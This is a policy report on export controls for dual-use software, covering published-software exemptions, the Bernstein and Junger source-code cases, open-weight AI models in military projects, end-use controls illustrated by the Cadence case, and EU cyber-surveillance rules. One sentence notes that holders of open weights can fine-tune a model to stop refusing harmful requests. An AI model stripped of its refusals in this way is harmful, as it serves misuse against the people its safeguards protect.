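The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) contains a general note on software that overrides the individual entries. It exempts mass-market programs, which shops sell from stock without restriction and buyers can install without much help from the supplier. It also exempts software "in the public domain". A similar note on technology exempts public-domain information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

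The EU control list of November 2025, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), repeats these notes almost word for word. It defines "in the public domain" as available without restrictions on further dissemination, and it doesn't count copyright as a restriction. Open-source programs can therefore qualify even though they are copyrighted. For nuclear items, the list exempts published technology but not published software, so a published paper on running an enrichment plant can be free of controls, while a program specially designed for the same job is controlled even if it is published.

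US law goes further than the EU note. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the official online edition of US federal regulations, puts unclassified software outside the dual-use export regulations altogether if it is available to the public without restrictions on dissemination. Posting the software on a public website is enough, and sending an algorithm or data set to a journal or a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it also qualifies. The EU note only takes software off the list, so on its wording a licence requirement based on the buyer or the use could still apply. For mass-market software, the United States instead has a licence exception that excludes a few countries under the strictest controls.

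The regimes also define exempt research differently, the EU by its purpose and the US by its openness. In the EU, basic scientific research is work that people do mainly to learn fundamental principles rather than for a practical aim. The US exempts "fundamental research", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) defines as work that researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

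Suppose a university team writes software to help drones navigate without satellite signals. The work has a practical aim, so it probably does not count as basic research in the EU. In the United States, it can count as fundamental research if the team is free to publish. A sponsor may check the manuscript for its own trade secrets. But if the team gives the sponsor a general right to block publication, the exemption does not apply until that restriction ends.

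The United States exempts published software from its export regulations, with two exceptions. One is for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. The other is for encryption, which has to meet extra conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* exempts a printed book of encryption source code, but the same code in electronic form is still subject to the regulations. Two lawsuits in the 1990s centred on that distinction.

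### Why governments exempt published software

The most practical reason for the exemption is that a foreign army can download any published program. The same argument about availability helped to raise the old limits on computer speed. Cremean calls it impossible to subject open-source AI models to export controls. That is largely true of copies already online, but a government can still require a licence before the first release, as the United States did with encryption.

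A licence requirement would slow research. Righetti and Boulanin say that open publication and open software make robotics results easier to reproduce, let more people enter the field and speed up the development of reliable systems. A researcher who needed a licence for each new version of a program could hardly work with colleagues abroad.

In the United States, controls on publishing source code also face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which block speech before it happens. If source code is speech, requiring a licence to publish it may be unconstitutional.

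### The Bernstein and Junger cases

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classified Snuffle as a munition and said he needed a licence to export the source code, a set of instructions in English, and an academic paper about the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

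Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument. US rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which convert data into a short code that is very hard to reverse and which have many other uses. He thought this distinction was absurd because anyone could easily turn a hash function into an encryption system. Snuffle showed how in less than four printed pages. The published code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user added one.

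The district court ruled for Bernstein, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that speech does not lose its protection just because it has a function.

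The majority also objected to the licensing procedure. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge a refusal in court, and officials had almost unlimited discretion. The majority kept its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not hold that all software is expressive."

Judge Nelson, who dissented, considered encryption code a tool. Most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code, so Nelson thought exporting it was more like conduct than speech. Judge Bright voted with the majority but acknowledged that Nelson had a valid point.

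In September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 the district court held that he lacked standing, meaning he was not entitled to bring the case.

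Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the website of a course about computers and the law. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class. Officials allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), they said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled encryption software.

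A district court ruled against Junger because it considered encryption code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it did not decide whether the export rules violated the First Amendment. The government had just changed them, so the court sent the case back for reconsideration.

These cases give developers a good argument against requiring a licence to publish source code, but they do not settle whether developers have a right to publish without one. The Ninth Circuit's objections to the procedure suggest that a licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

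Neither court considered model weights, which are harder to defend as speech. The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the fact that people read source code, and nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads Snuffle. But researchers publish weights so that others can test their results, and a court might consider that scientific communication.

### Open-source software in war

The exemption depends on how developers release software, not on how dangerous it is. A US company whose program matches a control-list entry may need a licence to sell it to one foreign customer under a confidentiality agreement. It usually doesn't need one to post the program online for everyone, including that customer. Few companies would give away a valuable product to avoid needing a licence, but universities and hobbyists routinely publish software, so some of the most widely available dual-use software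 is also the least controlled.

Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, drone software that is free to download, in kamikaze drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. 404 Media reported that the drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that began as a hobby project. Both programs' licences let anyone run them for any purpose.

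Other armed groups have had the same access. According to Righetti and Boulanin, the Islamic State and other non-state groups have misused commercial drones and open-source control software for almost a decade. The US military has its own version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of open software that its developers originally intended for civilian robots. Righetti and Boulanin caution that military use is not necessarily misuse. Many governments that want to keep drone software from the Islamic State are happy for Ukraine to have it, but both can download it once it is public.

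Righetti and Boulanin consider cheap commercial drones the main reason these weapons have spread, with open-source software and 3D printing also contributing. A restriction on autopilots would still have left those drones on sale.

### Llama in Chinese and American military projects

Meta published the weights of its Llama language models under a licence that prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a chatbot for military questions. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI.

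A few days later, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Scale AI, one of those contractors, made a version called Defense Llama. Later that month The Intercept reported that an advertisement for it showed the chatbot giving air-strike advice that experts considered worthless.

Both projects show that developers could adapt a general model for military customers, but not that the results were useful in combat. The evidence for the Chinese project is a research paper, which doesn't prove that any military unit used the chatbot. Meta's prohibition may have affected American contractors more than Chinese military researchers, because a contractor that ignored the licence could expect Meta to sue it in a US court.

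Chinese companies have since become leading publishers of open weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence with no ban on military use. OpenAI released open-weight models under a similarly permissive licence in August 2025. Foreign armed forces therefore no longer depend on Meta for a capable open model, and they may not need to break any licence terms to use one.

### Whether governments should control open weights

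The main argument for controlling open weights is that nobody can recall the copies once they are published, as with any program. Companies that run models on their own servers can block a user or correct a dangerous fault, and many enforce usage policies. Users who have the weights can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Cremean regards open-weight models as slightly better protected than fully open-source ones, because their developers keep the training data and source code private. This makes it harder to build a similar model from scratch but gives little protection against misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights already has a working model and can adapt it.

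Opponents of controls point to the benefits of openness in AI. Cremean writes that shared models let small companies join research that would otherwise have been concentrated in a few rich firms, and let more outsiders look for flaws and biases. Companies can also run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending confidential data to the developer. Developers benefit too, since a free model can attract customers for later products. Cremean cites an estimate that as many as 76% of AI codebases contain open-source components, so broad restrictions could disrupt a large part of the industry.

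Much of the disagreement is about what a particular release adds to the models people can already get. If a foreign developer is going to publish an equally capable model in six months, a control on an American model delays foreign users by six months at most. That delay might be worthwhile for a model unusually good at finding security flaws, because software companies could use the time to fix them. It would achieve little for a model that only summarises documents slightly better than other models do.

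A control would also have to apply before publication, when nobody knows exactly what users will do with the model. The developer can test for known dangers, but users may later combine the model with new data or tools. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by covering only closed-weight models. This protected open research, but it would also have let a developer escape the licence requirement for a powerful model by publishing its weights.

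### Alternatives to secrecy

Righetti and Boulanin call the indiscriminate closing of research "a very damaging response". They argue that developers can choose among many degrees of openness and should base the choice on the risk. Their example risk matrix scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two. A theoretical paper on drone swarms might score 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which gives a low risk of 3. Tested and documented software for the same swarm could score 3 for both, which gives a risk of 9 and would warrant drastic measures.

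Multiplying the ratings is simple, but Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that the assessment is partly subjective and that companies, academics and people who might be harmed by misuse will see it differently. They recommend including all these groups in the assessment and explaining the decision publicly.

A developer who finds a serious risk can leave out the most problematic details or publish a version with fewer functions. The developer can also release the work in stages and watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. For high-risk code, Righetti and Boulanin suggest requiring users to prove their identity through a trusted source and state what they intend to do before they get access. Companies that make synthetic genes already require this of their customers.

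They also want universities to teach dual-use risks in ordinary robotics courses, and funding agencies and journals to reward or require risk assessments. Professional societies could define risk levels and record real cases of misuse. The community would treat the most dangerous applications as "red lines" and refuse to support them. Developers could write these red lines into their licences and deny updates to people who cross them, although Righetti and Boulanin concede that such self-regulation might not be enough to hold anyone legally accountable.

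These measures suit new work better than programs like Betaflight, which anyone can copy from an existing user. A gate also depends on honest answers. Righetti and Boulanin want clear rules to prevent companies or governments from using it as an excuse to close off research.

Export law may also discourage developers from restricting who can get their software. Both the US and the EU exemptions require software to be available without restrictions on sharing it further. A developer who checks users and forbids them to pass the code on would probably lose the exemption, while one who posts the same code for everyone would keep it. For software on no control list, losing the exemption might only mean having to check for embargoed countries and prohibited users. For listed software, it could mean needing an export licence.

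## Tests based on who will use it and for what

When a program's purpose is hard to tell from the software itself, officials can ask who is buying it and what the buyer plans to do with it. These tests can apply to software that is not on any control list. Cremean notes that unlisted items of US origin are still subject to end-user and end-use controls. These controls largely do not apply to published open-source software, because the US export regulations do not cover it.

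### Catch-all controls

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item if it is intended for a forbidden use. According to SIPRI, these controls can cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the systems that deliver them, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. For example, a company may be able to sell an airflow simulation program to a car maker without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the buyer will use the program to design a nuclear missile. The European Union has a similar catch-all for unlisted surveillance technology.

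US controls on military use also apply to some countries that are not under a UN embargo. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence for every item subject to the export regulations if the exporter knows that it is going to a military user in Russia or Belarus. For China and four other countries, the rule covers only listed items. It does not require a licence to send unlisted software to an ordinary Chinese army unit, unless BIS has told the exporter that one is needed.

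The rule defines "military" broadly. A military end user can be an army, a national police force, a government intelligence agency, or anyone whose work is intended to support military items. Military end use includes contributing to the development, production or maintenance of such items. A contractor's use of software to design a missile part is therefore a military end use, even though the software never becomes part of the missile.

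A stricter rule applies to sales to military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, and officials normally refuse a licence. It lists agencies such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. An exporter that could sell a word processor to a Chinese infantry unit without a licence would need one to sell it to that bureau.

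BIS introduced the military-intelligence controls in January 2021 with *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. The rule also requires Americans to get a licence for some activities, even if the item involved is outside the export regulations. An American engineer might therefore need a licence to help the GRU install a free program that anyone can download.

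| US control | Items it covers | Buyers or uses |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Items subject to the export regulations | Certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities |
| Military end use, Russia and Belarus | All items subject to the regulations | Military, police and intelligence bodies, and those who support military items |
| Military end use, China and four other countries | Items on a set list | The same kinds of buyers |
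| Military intelligence | All items subject to the regulations | Military intelligence bodies of China, Russia and several other countries |
| Entity List | Whatever each entry specifies | Named buyers |

BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military use. Officials may do this orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. The AI company Anthropic received an is-informed letter in June 2026. A company that has not received a letter must still follow the general rules.

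### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

The Entity List names buyers, which leaves exporters with less of this judgement to make. A committee from several US government departments can add an organisation if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters then have to check the customer's name and address against the list. China has a similar list, and in April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items to 16 US organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026).

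A listed company can try to get around its listing by buying through a subsidiary with another name. To prevent this, BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025, which extends the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. An exporter that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner would have to work out how much of the customer that owner holds. If it couldn't, it would have to treat the sale as one that may need a licence.

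The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list is therefore not restricted merely because of who owns it. The exporter must still follow up on signs that the subsidiary is buying for its parent.

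DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of a truce between the two governments. China extended the suspension of its controls on the 16 US organisations at the same time, also for two months, and Xinhua linked that decision to trade talks. The subsidiaries' legal status changed because both governments had other aims, although the subsidiaries are no less likely than before to pass software to their parents.

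### What an exporter has to know

The military end-use and military-intelligence rules apply if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user at the time of export. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* quotes the legal definition, which includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided finding out.

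Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a company can believe what a customer tells it, and has no general duty to investigate, unless there is a "red flag", meaning an unusual circumstance that suggests a forbidden use, user or destination. If there is one, the company has to ask questions. It can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. A company also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff not to let customers discuss how they will use a product. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

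One red flag in the guidance is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others include a customer with little business background, a buyer who offers cash for something very expensive, and one who declines routine installation. Many of the red flags, such as odd packaging, a strange shipping route or a request for equipment with the wrong voltage, apply to physical goods but not to downloads. Two newer ones suit software better. One is a new customer whose managers overlap with those of a company on the list, and the other is a new customer who wants a product that the seller made for a buyer now on the list.

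### Cadence and the military university

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware that customers use to design chips for phones, cars, medical equipment and supercomputers. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It admitted that its products had gone to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is led by the Central Military Commission. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions.

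The software needed a licence because of the buyer. It would have attracted little attention under the other tests, because it was either on no list or in a category that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

NUDT bought from Cadence's Chinese subsidiary under the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which had been a customer since 2002. Cadence's customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. According to BIS, that address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. In May 2015, three months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the name NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, a sales employee told an NUDT professor that the customer could keep the name CSCC or choose another, and the professor agreed to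 keep it.

NUDT's involvement was poorly hidden. Staff emailed licence keys to NUDT addresses, and a 2017 order agreement named NUDT as a party. Technicians installed hardware on the campus, which one of them described as a "military based campus". The sales employee had a strong reason not to ask questions, because commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of the employee's pay in 2020.

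Compliance staff knew less, at least at first. Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer, who told colleagues about NUDT's listing the day it happened and trained the Chinese sales staff to report customers with military links. The Department of Justice's *Information*, the formal charge, states that some employees hid the real destination from the compliance staff or failed to disclose it. In October 2019 a sales manager had a colleague recall an internal email that linked CSCC to the Chinese army and resend it without the reference.

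Finance staff had other clues in April 2020, when managers considered giving CSCC credit. A credit manager reported that "there is literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Managers relied on CSCC's payment history instead, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC.

In mid-2020, after BIS changed its rules on military end use, compliance staff reviewed Cadence's Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed. But Cadence's own files contained NUDT email addresses and showed that hardware was on the NUDT campus. Cadence ended the account in September.

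Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for the same series of supercomputers. Phytium was a real company with its own addresses, and it promised in writing that its products would not support military items. But CSCC's head had told a Cadence executive that CSCC was effectively Phytium. A deputy general counsel who helped arrange the transfer wrote that CSCC and Phytium were related "with respect to all these transactions". The government was already investigating by the time Cadence stopped transferring software and chip designs to Phytium in March 2021, a week before Phytium was added to the Entity List.

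The government counted 56 illegal exports to NUDT worth $45.3 million. Cadence agreed to forfeit that amount, pay a criminal fine of $72.5 million and pay BIS a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Parts of the last two payments count towards each other, so the actual total is:

$45.3 million + $95.3 million = $140.6 million

This penalty matches the "over $140 million" in the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. It is about three times the value of the exports, which may not be enough to deter everyone. If a company made a 30% profit on such sales, it would earn about $13.6 million, so the average penalty would exceed the profit only if regulators caught more than about one such scheme in ten. This estimate leaves out legal fees, lost reputation and the risk that employees go to prison.

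The criminal charge required Cadence to have acted knowingly and wilfully, while BIS alleged only that it had reason to know. CSCC had signed a letter of assurance in January 2019 and Phytium signed one in 2020, but Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* points out that neither letter was enough to protect Cadence given the red flags.

### Why buyers are harder to check for software

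Much of the evidence against CSCC came from hardware, because somebody had to deliver, install and repair it. Sales of software alone were worth about $2.6 million, or 6% of the total. NUDT staff downloaded programs from Cadence's website, some through accounts registered with Phytium email addresses. If CSCC had bought only software and used a neutral email address, no technician would have visited a military campus.

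Shipments of physical goods also appear in trade records. BIS advises banks to check their customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, against lists of firms that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia. Those lists come from public trade data. A program sent over the internet does not normally pass through customs, so a similar list of software resellers would be much harder to compile.

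Front companies cost little to set up, and official lists are slow to include them. BIS warned Cadence about CSCC in November 2021 and added the name to the Entity List in June 2022, more than seven years after listing NUDT. A program that only compared customers' names with the list would have approved every sale Cadence made to CSCC.

An honest buyer can also resell the software or change its plans. The rules depend on what the exporter knows at the time of export, so a seller who had no reason for suspicion has not broken the military end-use rule if a customer starts designing weapons two years later. Transfers of software are also harder to detect than transfers of a machine tool. An inspector can see whether the tool has moved, but finding a program on the buyer's computer doesn't rule out another copy elsewhere.

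Software that needs regular updates or licence keys gives the seller further chances to check. Once a seller knows that an export was illegal, US rules forbid it to service the item. Keys can also limit the damage from a mistake. Cadence's records show that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian company Mikron downloaded its software after BIS had listed them, because of gaps in Cadence's systems, but never received the keys to unlock most of those downloads. A program that works without the seller's help lacks this protection.

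Some customers do civilian and military work with the same software. A chip company might use one design program for both a phone processor and a missile component, with the same engineers and much of the same code. The military end-use rule covers items intended "entirely or in part" for military use, so even a small military project can mean that the whole sale needs a licence. But the seller sees only an order from a chip company, and even an honest customer might not know which of its future products an army will buy.

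### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion raises particular concern about customers with both civilian and military ties. The policy, which became a national strategy in the 2010s, encourages the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, people and facilities. Supporters of broad controls argue that almost any Chinese technology company could therefore pass software to the army, willingly or under pressure, so there is little point in checking whether a particular buyer is civilian.

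Sceptics argue that companies do not necessarily do what the government wants. Established arms makers have reasons to protect their contracts from newcomers, secrecy rules make military work awkward for ordinary companies, and many firms can earn more from civilian customers. The policy needs subsidies to persuade companies to take part, so it has not yet made them all part of the army.

The evidence supports a position between these two. The procurement notices that McFaul and colleagues studied show that the army buys AI from companies outside the traditional defence sector, but only a tiny share of Chinese companies win such contracts. The notices leave out secret contracts and informal cooperation, such as between NUDT and Phytium, where some people used email addresses from both. They also can't show what a company would do if the army asked for help.

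The legal definition of a military end user includes any organisation whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, but it sets no minimum share of military work. It is therefore unclear whether a company with one army contract and a thousand civilian ones would count. American technology companies also sell to their own armed forces, so if another country adopted the same definition and read it strictly, many of them would be military end users.

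Regulators can use a test that does not depend on military links, such as where a company has its headquarters, which is easier to establish than its future military work. A US rule of November 2026 restricts advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The drawback is that the rule treats a Chinese hospital group much like a Chinese arms maker.

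### A hypothetical screening programme

Even a good screening system produces mostly false alarms if illegal sales are rare. Suppose that a software company makes 100,000 foreign sales a year, that 100 of them are diverted to forbidden users, and that its screening catches 90% of the diverted sales and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The system would correctly flag 90 sales and wrongly flag 1,998.

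diverted sales flagged = 0.90 × 100 = 90

legitimate sales flagged = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

share of flags that are real = 90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%

The company has to investigate about 2,090 sales, and roughly 96% of them are innocent. If each investigation takes four hours, the work will occupy about five people full time. Staff who see about 22 false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

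The screening is still useful. A flagged sale is 43 times as likely to be diverted as an average one, and only 10 diverted sales get through. Reducing false alarms would help more than catching those 10. If the system wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate sales instead of 2%, the company would have only about 290 cases to investigate, and 31% of them would be real diversions.

The assumed 90% detection rate is probably too high for buyers who disguise themselves well. If the system caught only 30%, the company would still have to investigate more than 2,000 sales, but 70 diverted sales would get through. The missed sales might also be the most dangerous, because a military laboratory can afford a better disguise than a careless reseller can.

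### Whether end-use controls change outcomes

The main argument for these controls is that they can restrict a program for some buyers and uses but not others. A technical threshold applies equally to Cadence's software whether the buyer is a hearing-aid maker or a weapons laboratory, while an end-use control can allow the first sale and stop the second. Officials can also add a buyer to the Entity List without writing a technical definition that would bind other customers.

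Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI wants states to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users, where AI models might be used in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Brockmann also wants governments to say more clearly which uses of AI should trigger a control. Without clear definitions, exporters can't recognise forbidden uses. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not know they count as exporters.

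The Cadence case offers some evidence that the controls affect what buyers can get. In 2016 a sales employee reported that the "recent embargo" had made it awkward for American companies to bid publicly and that one of the university's purchasing plans had fallen through. The 2020 change to the military end-use rule directly prompted the review that led Cadence to close the CSCC account. The hardware transfers to Phytium never took place. Cadence also hired more compliance staff and improved its screening.

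But NUDT kept receiving Cadence's products for more than five years after it was listed. When Cadence stopped, CSCC's head complained that other American companies were still selling to CSCC, and named them. If that was true, Cadence's compliance may have moved some of the business to its competitors.

Enforcement cases are also a poor guide to how well the controls work, because they record sales that broke the rules, while sales that companies refused seldom appear in public documents. A better estimate would compare what listed organisations could buy before and after their listing, including from foreign suppliers and through front companies. Researchers would miss much of the software trade, though, for the same reasons that regulators do.

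## Controls on surveillance software

End-use controls have to specify a forbidden user or a forbidden use, and both are hard to define for surveillance software. The usual customer is a police force or an intelligence agency, and democracies buy the same tools as dictatorships. US rules partly address this by counting national police forces as military end users, but only for exports to a few countries. For exports elsewhere, police count as civilians, and a force that uses the software to silence critics may be following its own country's law.

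*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), the main article of an Associated Press investigation, describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who tried to petition the government in Beijing about the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and the authorities receive details of their train tickets, hotel bookings and phone calls. Two members of the family face trial for disrupting the work of the state, which carries a sentence of up to ten years. An exporter that asked only whether the police were civilians, or whether they were acting legally in China, would find no reason to refuse the sale.

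The European Union judges the use of exported surveillance software by international standards. Its rules refer to serious violations of human rights or the laws of war and to "internal repression", which includes torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Police may still tap a suspect's phone if the law provides for it and the measure is necessary and proportionate. Licensing officials therefore have to judge how a foreign police force behaves, which is more contentious than judging whether a company makes missiles.

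### The EU definition

Some surveillance tools are on the EU control list and need a licence for any destination outside the EU, even if the buyer's purpose is legitimate. They include:

- equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic
- systems that analyse internet traffic on national networks
- tools for delivering and controlling intrusion software
- police software for analysing intercepted communications
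- tools for breaking encryption
- some tools for extracting data from seized devices

For unlisted products, Article 5 of the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation contains a catch-all control. It applies only to "cyber-surveillance items", which are dual-use items that meet all of these conditions:

1. Their makers specially designed them to enable surveillance.
2. The surveillance is covert.
3. It is directed at natural persons, meaning living people and not machines or places.
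4. It works by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data. Any one of these is enough.
5. The data come from information and telecommunication systems.

Official guidance on these terms followed in October 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) treat a product as specially designed if it was developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if it also has other uses. The same passage refers to products whose technical features are suitable for covert surveillance and "objectively enable" it. These two descriptions can conflict, because a program for spotting shoplifters might be suitable for following journalists even if its developers never intended that use. Exporters will probably rely on the main-purpose reading, because the guidelines also exclude products used purely for billing, marketing or network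 security.

Surveillance is covert if people do not know about it and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. Even a camera in plain view can be part of covert surveillance if somebody uses its pictures for a purpose that the people in them do not know about.

### Spyware, faces, locations and video

Spyware easily meets the definition because it enters a phone without the owner's knowledge and is designed to read the phone's contents. Much of it is already on the control list, so Article 5 matters mainly for products that fall outside the list's technical descriptions.

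Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as well as its addresses, has many legitimate uses in cybersecurity, but some surveillance tools also depend on it, according to SIPRI. The European Union (2021) names it alongside intrusion as a particular concern in the preamble to the regulation, but only in products specially designed for covert surveillance. The definition may therefore cover a censor's monitoring system but not a firewall that inspects packets in the same way.

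Facial recognition does not automatically qualify either. Using it to unlock a phone, for example, is not surveillance. Software that analyses stored video could meet the definition, but the Council of the European Union says exporters must still examine carefully whether the software was specially designed for covert surveillance.

The guidelines describe location tracking by police who follow suspects and by companies that measure movement in shopping streets, track off-site staff or target advertisements. They do not distinguish between these uses. The definition implies that a system is not covert if it tells lorry drivers that their employer is tracking them. An advertising company's database of phone locations is harder to classify. Many of the people in it do not know how precisely it records their movements, but its main purpose is commercial. It would therefore probably escape control,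 even though a security service could use it to find out who attended a protest.

Ordinary video cameras, including high-resolution ones that film public places, are outside the definition of a cyber-surveillance item because they do not take data from an information system. A complete system that combines the same cameras with artificial intelligence could meet the definition. If one company exports the cameras, another exports general image-analysis software and the police connect the two, it is possible that neither company exported a cyber-surveillance item.

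The emphasis on covert tools was partly a political choice. The European Commission had proposed controls on biometric tools, such as facial recognition, but industry and some member states resisted (Bromley and Maletta, *Export Controls and Spyware*, SIPRI, 2025). Most governments have been unwilling to control overt surveillance tools because they fear disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. In July 2024 the United States proposed requiring licences for certain facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

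### What an exporter has to find out

An exporter needs a licence under Article 5 if its national authority tells it that a cyber-surveillance item may be intended for repression or serious violations. The exporter must also investigate for itself and notify the authority if it learns that a customer intends such a use. The authority then decides whether to require a licence.

The Council of the European Union recommends that exporters check the product against the definition, consider how someone could misuse it, and examine the customer, any resellers and the human rights situation in the destination. They should then act on what they find and abandon the sale if necessary. Red flags include advertising that mentions covert surveillance, reports of misuse of a similar product, and a customer with obvious links to a government with a record of repression.

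The duty to notify is weaker than this list suggests, because an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. Knowing that misuse is possible is not enough, whereas US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. An EU exporter is not allowed to simply stay passive, but customers rarely put plans for misuse in writing. Suppose a company learns that a police force has used similar software to identify and arrest peaceful demonstrators. Despite several red flags, the company could still argue that it does not know what the police intend to do with this particular copy, though a cautious company would notify the authority anyway.

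Article 5 is also limited to products that meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, whereas the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction can apply to any unlisted item. A company that sells an ordinary database therefore has no duty under Article 5 to tell anyone, even if it knows that a secret police force will use the database to organise arrests.

### Licences granted and refused

In 2024 EU member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, granted 293 licences and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20. Refusals fell from 5.7% to 4.2% of these decisions. Bromley and Maletta report 37 refusals for 2022.

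Fewer refusals could mean that officials have become more lenient, or that companies have learnt not to apply for sales they expect officials to block. The published figures don't show which, partly because they list technologies and destinations separately. A reader can learn how many applications concerned intrusion software, but not which countries it was for. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* describes a report in which Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, criticised this practice. According to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network, the group also reported that intrusion software and interception systems had gone from Bulgaria, Poland and other member states to countries such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda.

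Most of the 2024 applications (233) were for telecommunications interception systems. Another 46 were for communications monitoring software and 18 were for intrusion software. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that there were none for forensic tools, which extract data from phones and computers. Yet Bromley and Maletta found at least 15 companies in the EU that supply such tools. They had earlier noted only two applications for them in 2021 and 2022 combined, and they suggest that many of the products may not meet the technical thresholds on the list. If so, a police force can buy such a tool without any official examining the sale.

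### Who makes surveillance tools, and where controls miss them

Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies in 31 countries that make spyware and other tools of covert surveillance. Half of the companies are in Europe. Only 43 make spyware, and 25 of those are in India, Israel or Italy. The true totals are probably higher, especially for China and Russia, where public information is scarcer. The companies range widely, from Nokia and Ericsson, which build phone networks that by law must allow authorities to intercept communications, to NSO Group, which sells tools for breaking into phones.

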